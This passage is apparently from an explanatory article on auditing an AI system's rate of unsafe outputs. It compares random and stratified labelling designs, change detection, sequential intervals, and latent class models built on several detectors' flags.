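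In 99.5% of the simulated audits, every interval in the sequence contained the true rate, but the final intervals were wider on average than ordinary ones. The guarantee also assumes that the true rate stays constant, as it might for one fixed model given independently drawn tasks. It doesn't cover a model that its developer updates during the audit.

Dobi and colleagues track changes in the rate by comparing the averages of two seven-day periods, which lets Pinterest detect relative changes of about 5.0% to 6.5% with 80% power. When an alert fires, the system labels the same posts again and experts check the ones that most affect the estimate. In many policy areas, labelling problems and changes in content cause more of the daily fluctuation than sampling error does, so more labels alone would not remove it.

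The same calculation applies to two monthly audits of the invented system, each with 2,000 labeled outputs. If each audit labels 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged outputs, the auditor could reliably detect a rise in the unsafe rate from 2% to about 2.6%. If each audit instead draws its 2,000 at random from all outputs, the rate would have to rise to about 3.2% before the auditor could reliably detect the change.

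### When a latent class model is still useful

With very few labels, a random sample may contain no unsafe outputs, so a model may be the only way to get an informative estimate. Shanmugam and colleagues found that their mixture model helped most when there were few labels. When estimating classifiers' accuracy, its error was 5.6 times lower than that of labels alone with 20 labels, 3.0 times lower with 50, and 1.6 times lower with 100. They did not test prevalence estimates for classes as rare as most unsafe outputs.

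An auditor may also want to know how good the detectors are. The two samples of 1,000 labels estimate the unsafe rate well, but they only place A's sensitivity between 72% and 99%, because that estimate depends on the two unsafe outputs in the samples that A missed. A latent class model can narrow this range using the other detectors' flags. It also estimates the probability that each output is unsafe, which helps the auditor decide which ones to remove or review.

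Reviewers' mistakes are another reason to model errors, because none of these sampling designs corrects for them. A latent class model can correct for them by treating the reviewer's label as one more imperfect measurement.

If the labels are reliable, the auditor can use a latent class model's probabilities as the guesses in the weighted estimator without assuming the model is correct. Suppose the auditor fits the model to the unlabelled flags of A, B and C, then has reviewers label 2,000 random outputs. If the detectors' errors are independent, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the labels alone. If A and B share false alarms, the model's own estimate is 3.3%, but the weighted estimate still averages 2%, with a standard error of about 0.24 points.
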